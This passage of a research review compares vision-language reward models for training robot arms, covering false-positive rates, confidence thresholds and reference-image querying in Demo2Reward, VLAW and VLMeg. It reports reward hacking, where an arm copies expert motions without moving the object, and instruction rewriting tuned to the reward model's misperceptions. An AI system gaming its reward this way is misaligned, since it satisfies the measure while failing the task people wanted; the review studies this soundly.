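The score for an instruction is (1 − FPR) + 0.01 × TPR. Lowering the false positive rate by one percentage point therefore adds as much to the score as raising the true positive rate by 100 points. An instruction that makes the model always answer "no" would score 1.00 and a perfect one 1.01, so the search can easily get stuck on an instruction that rejects everything. The fresh starts are meant to prevent this.

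On a can-moving task, the rewritten instruction reduced false positives from 26.1 per cent to zero, but also reduced true positives from 100 to 68.8 per cent. On a square-nut task, true positives fell from 33.3 to 6.7 per cent. Policies still learned better with the rewritten instructions on both tasks, which suggests that a robot can learn despite many missed successes if there are few false positives. However, the zero false-positive rate comes from three demonstrations that were cut short. These include none of the robot's own failures, so the robot could still fail in a new way that the model scores as a success.

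Demo2Reward raised success rates by up to 40 per cent in four Meta-World tasks. Gumbsch and colleagues also trained a real arm to put a lid that it was already holding on a pot. With the rewritten instruction, the arm did about as well as with a true reward calculated from its position. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20 per cent higher than with the original instruction.

The search turned "Push a mug under a coffee machine" into a paragraph whose criteria include a small green dot near the machine's spout. A new instruction for closing a box requires that the box be "visibly lifted off the table", which was not part of the original request. Another describes a blue stick as red because the reward model tends to perceive it that way. The search thus finds a description that fits how this model interprets these videos, which may differ from what the speaker wanted. It also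 has to be repeated, with new demonstrations, for every new request.

### Being stricter, and asking at the right moment

A simpler remedy is to require more confidence from the reward model. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to answer whether a robot had completed its instruction. On 40 attempts that people had labelled, the model's yes-or-no answers classified 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures as successes. The researchers then counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which they report substantially reduced false positives.

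A strict reward model does little harm in VLAW because good attempts that it rejects are easy to replace. Most attempts take place in a video model that predicts what the cameras would show as the robot moves. VLAW generated 500 attempts for each type of task, kept the ones the reward model accepted, and trained the policy, π0.5, to imitate them along with its real successes. Strictness does more harm when a robot learns by trial and error and succeeds once in 50 attempts, because it has few successes to learn from.

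After two rounds, average success on five types of real task had risen from 46.0 to 86.8 per cent, compared with 75.2 per cent for a policy that imitated only its real successes. The researchers did not compare policies trained with and without the threshold, so how much it contributed to the gain is unknown. The policy also had only two rounds to exploit the reward model's mistakes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it thousands of chances.

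VLMeg, from October 2026, instead queries the model only when it is likely to judge well. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, argue that vision-language models are better at answering a clear question about an image than at estimating progress. They train a video generator on three to five expert videos and use it to generate a video of what success should look like from the current starting position. A small network compares the robot's camera images with the end of this video. If no image is similar enough, the attempt gets no success reward. Otherwise, GPT-5.5 receives the most similar image, the starting image and the generated picture of success, and answers 1 or 0.

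Two small tests on closing a tap show why this helps. The model judged every image correctly with the reference pictures, but only 42 per cent correctly without them. It was also always right when the arm was close to its position in the expert videos. When the arm was far from that position, the model did no better than chance, answering "no" 80 per cent of the time whether or not the tap was closed.

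The robot also receives a smaller reward at every step for resembling the generated video. When this was the only reward, the arm copied the expert's movements without moving the object, a familiar form of reward hacking. Asking GPT-5.5 about the last image of every attempt also worked less well than choosing which image to show it, despite using more calls. In Liu and colleagues' learning curves, the complete method did better than five other reward models, including RoboReward, on 12 Meta-World tasks and better than RoboReward on three real-robot tasks. People stepped in to help the real arm during training, though less often as it improved.

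VLMeg and *RoboReward* disagree less than they seem to about whether a model should judge success or progress. VLMeg also gives the robot a measure of progress, but it gets that measure from the similarity between images and leaves the final decision to the vision-language model. The person who rewarded the WidowX gave only 1 or 0, and that arm had the highest success rates, so a success-or-failure reward can work well when it is accurate and the robot already has some skill.

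The next table applies the measured error rates to the earlier example of 1,000 attempts with 50 successes. The rates come from different tasks and kinds of video, so the table shows how much such errors matter, not which method is best.

| Reward model | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Rewards that are earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo2Reward's can task, original instruction | 50 | 248 | 17% |
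| Demo2Reward's can task, rewritten instruction | 34 | 0 | 100% |
| VLAW, plain yes or no | 34 | 422 | 7% |
| VLMeg's tap task, arm far from the expert's position | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| VLMeg's tap task, arm close to the expert's position | 50 | 0 | 100% |

Random approval would give a reward of 5 per cent, since 5 per cent of the attempts succeed. VLMeg avoids those cases by excluding them from its queries. However, a robot that completes a task in a way that doesn't resemble the generated video gets no success reward. This matters little for closing a tap but would matter a great deal for a request like "Tidy the table".

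### Short instructions, and policies that never receive them

The instructions in these trials are simple. SOLE-R1's 22 instructions for the real robot and Meta-World, such as "Open the drawer" and "Pick up the can", average about four words. VLMeg's real-robot tasks were closing a drawer, picking up an apple and stacking a cube. By comparison, instructions averaged eight words in the Playhouse and 29 in Room-to-Room.

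*RoboReward*'s data are more varied and include tasks that RoboArena's evaluators worded themselves, but the researchers cleaned up the language. They used a model to correct spelling and grammar, so that "palce dishes in the dish rack" became "place the dishes in the dish rack". They also told GPT-5 mini to reject an example if the instruction used the wrong name for an important object, and not to accept loose synonyms for it. These rules make the scores more reliable, but they also remove the kinds of mistakes that people made in SHIFTT's tests. A reward model may need practice with such mistakes, as SHIFTT's agents did.

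In most of these experiments, only the reward model received the instruction. The WidowX received a picture of the goal instead, and the policies trained with SOLE-R1 and Demo2Reward received camera images and sometimes the arm's position. Each policy learned only one task, so it didn't need an instruction. These trials therefore test whether a reward model can interpret a short instruction well enough to train a robot on one task, not whether the robot can follow instructions.

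VLAW comes closer, because one policy receives the instruction and learns all the tasks. In its stacking task, four coloured blocks lie on the table and the instruction specifies which to put on which. The scene doesn't reveal which of the 12 possible instructions is the right one. The success rate rose from 62 to 92 per cent over 50 trials, though every instruction followed the pattern "stack block A on block B".
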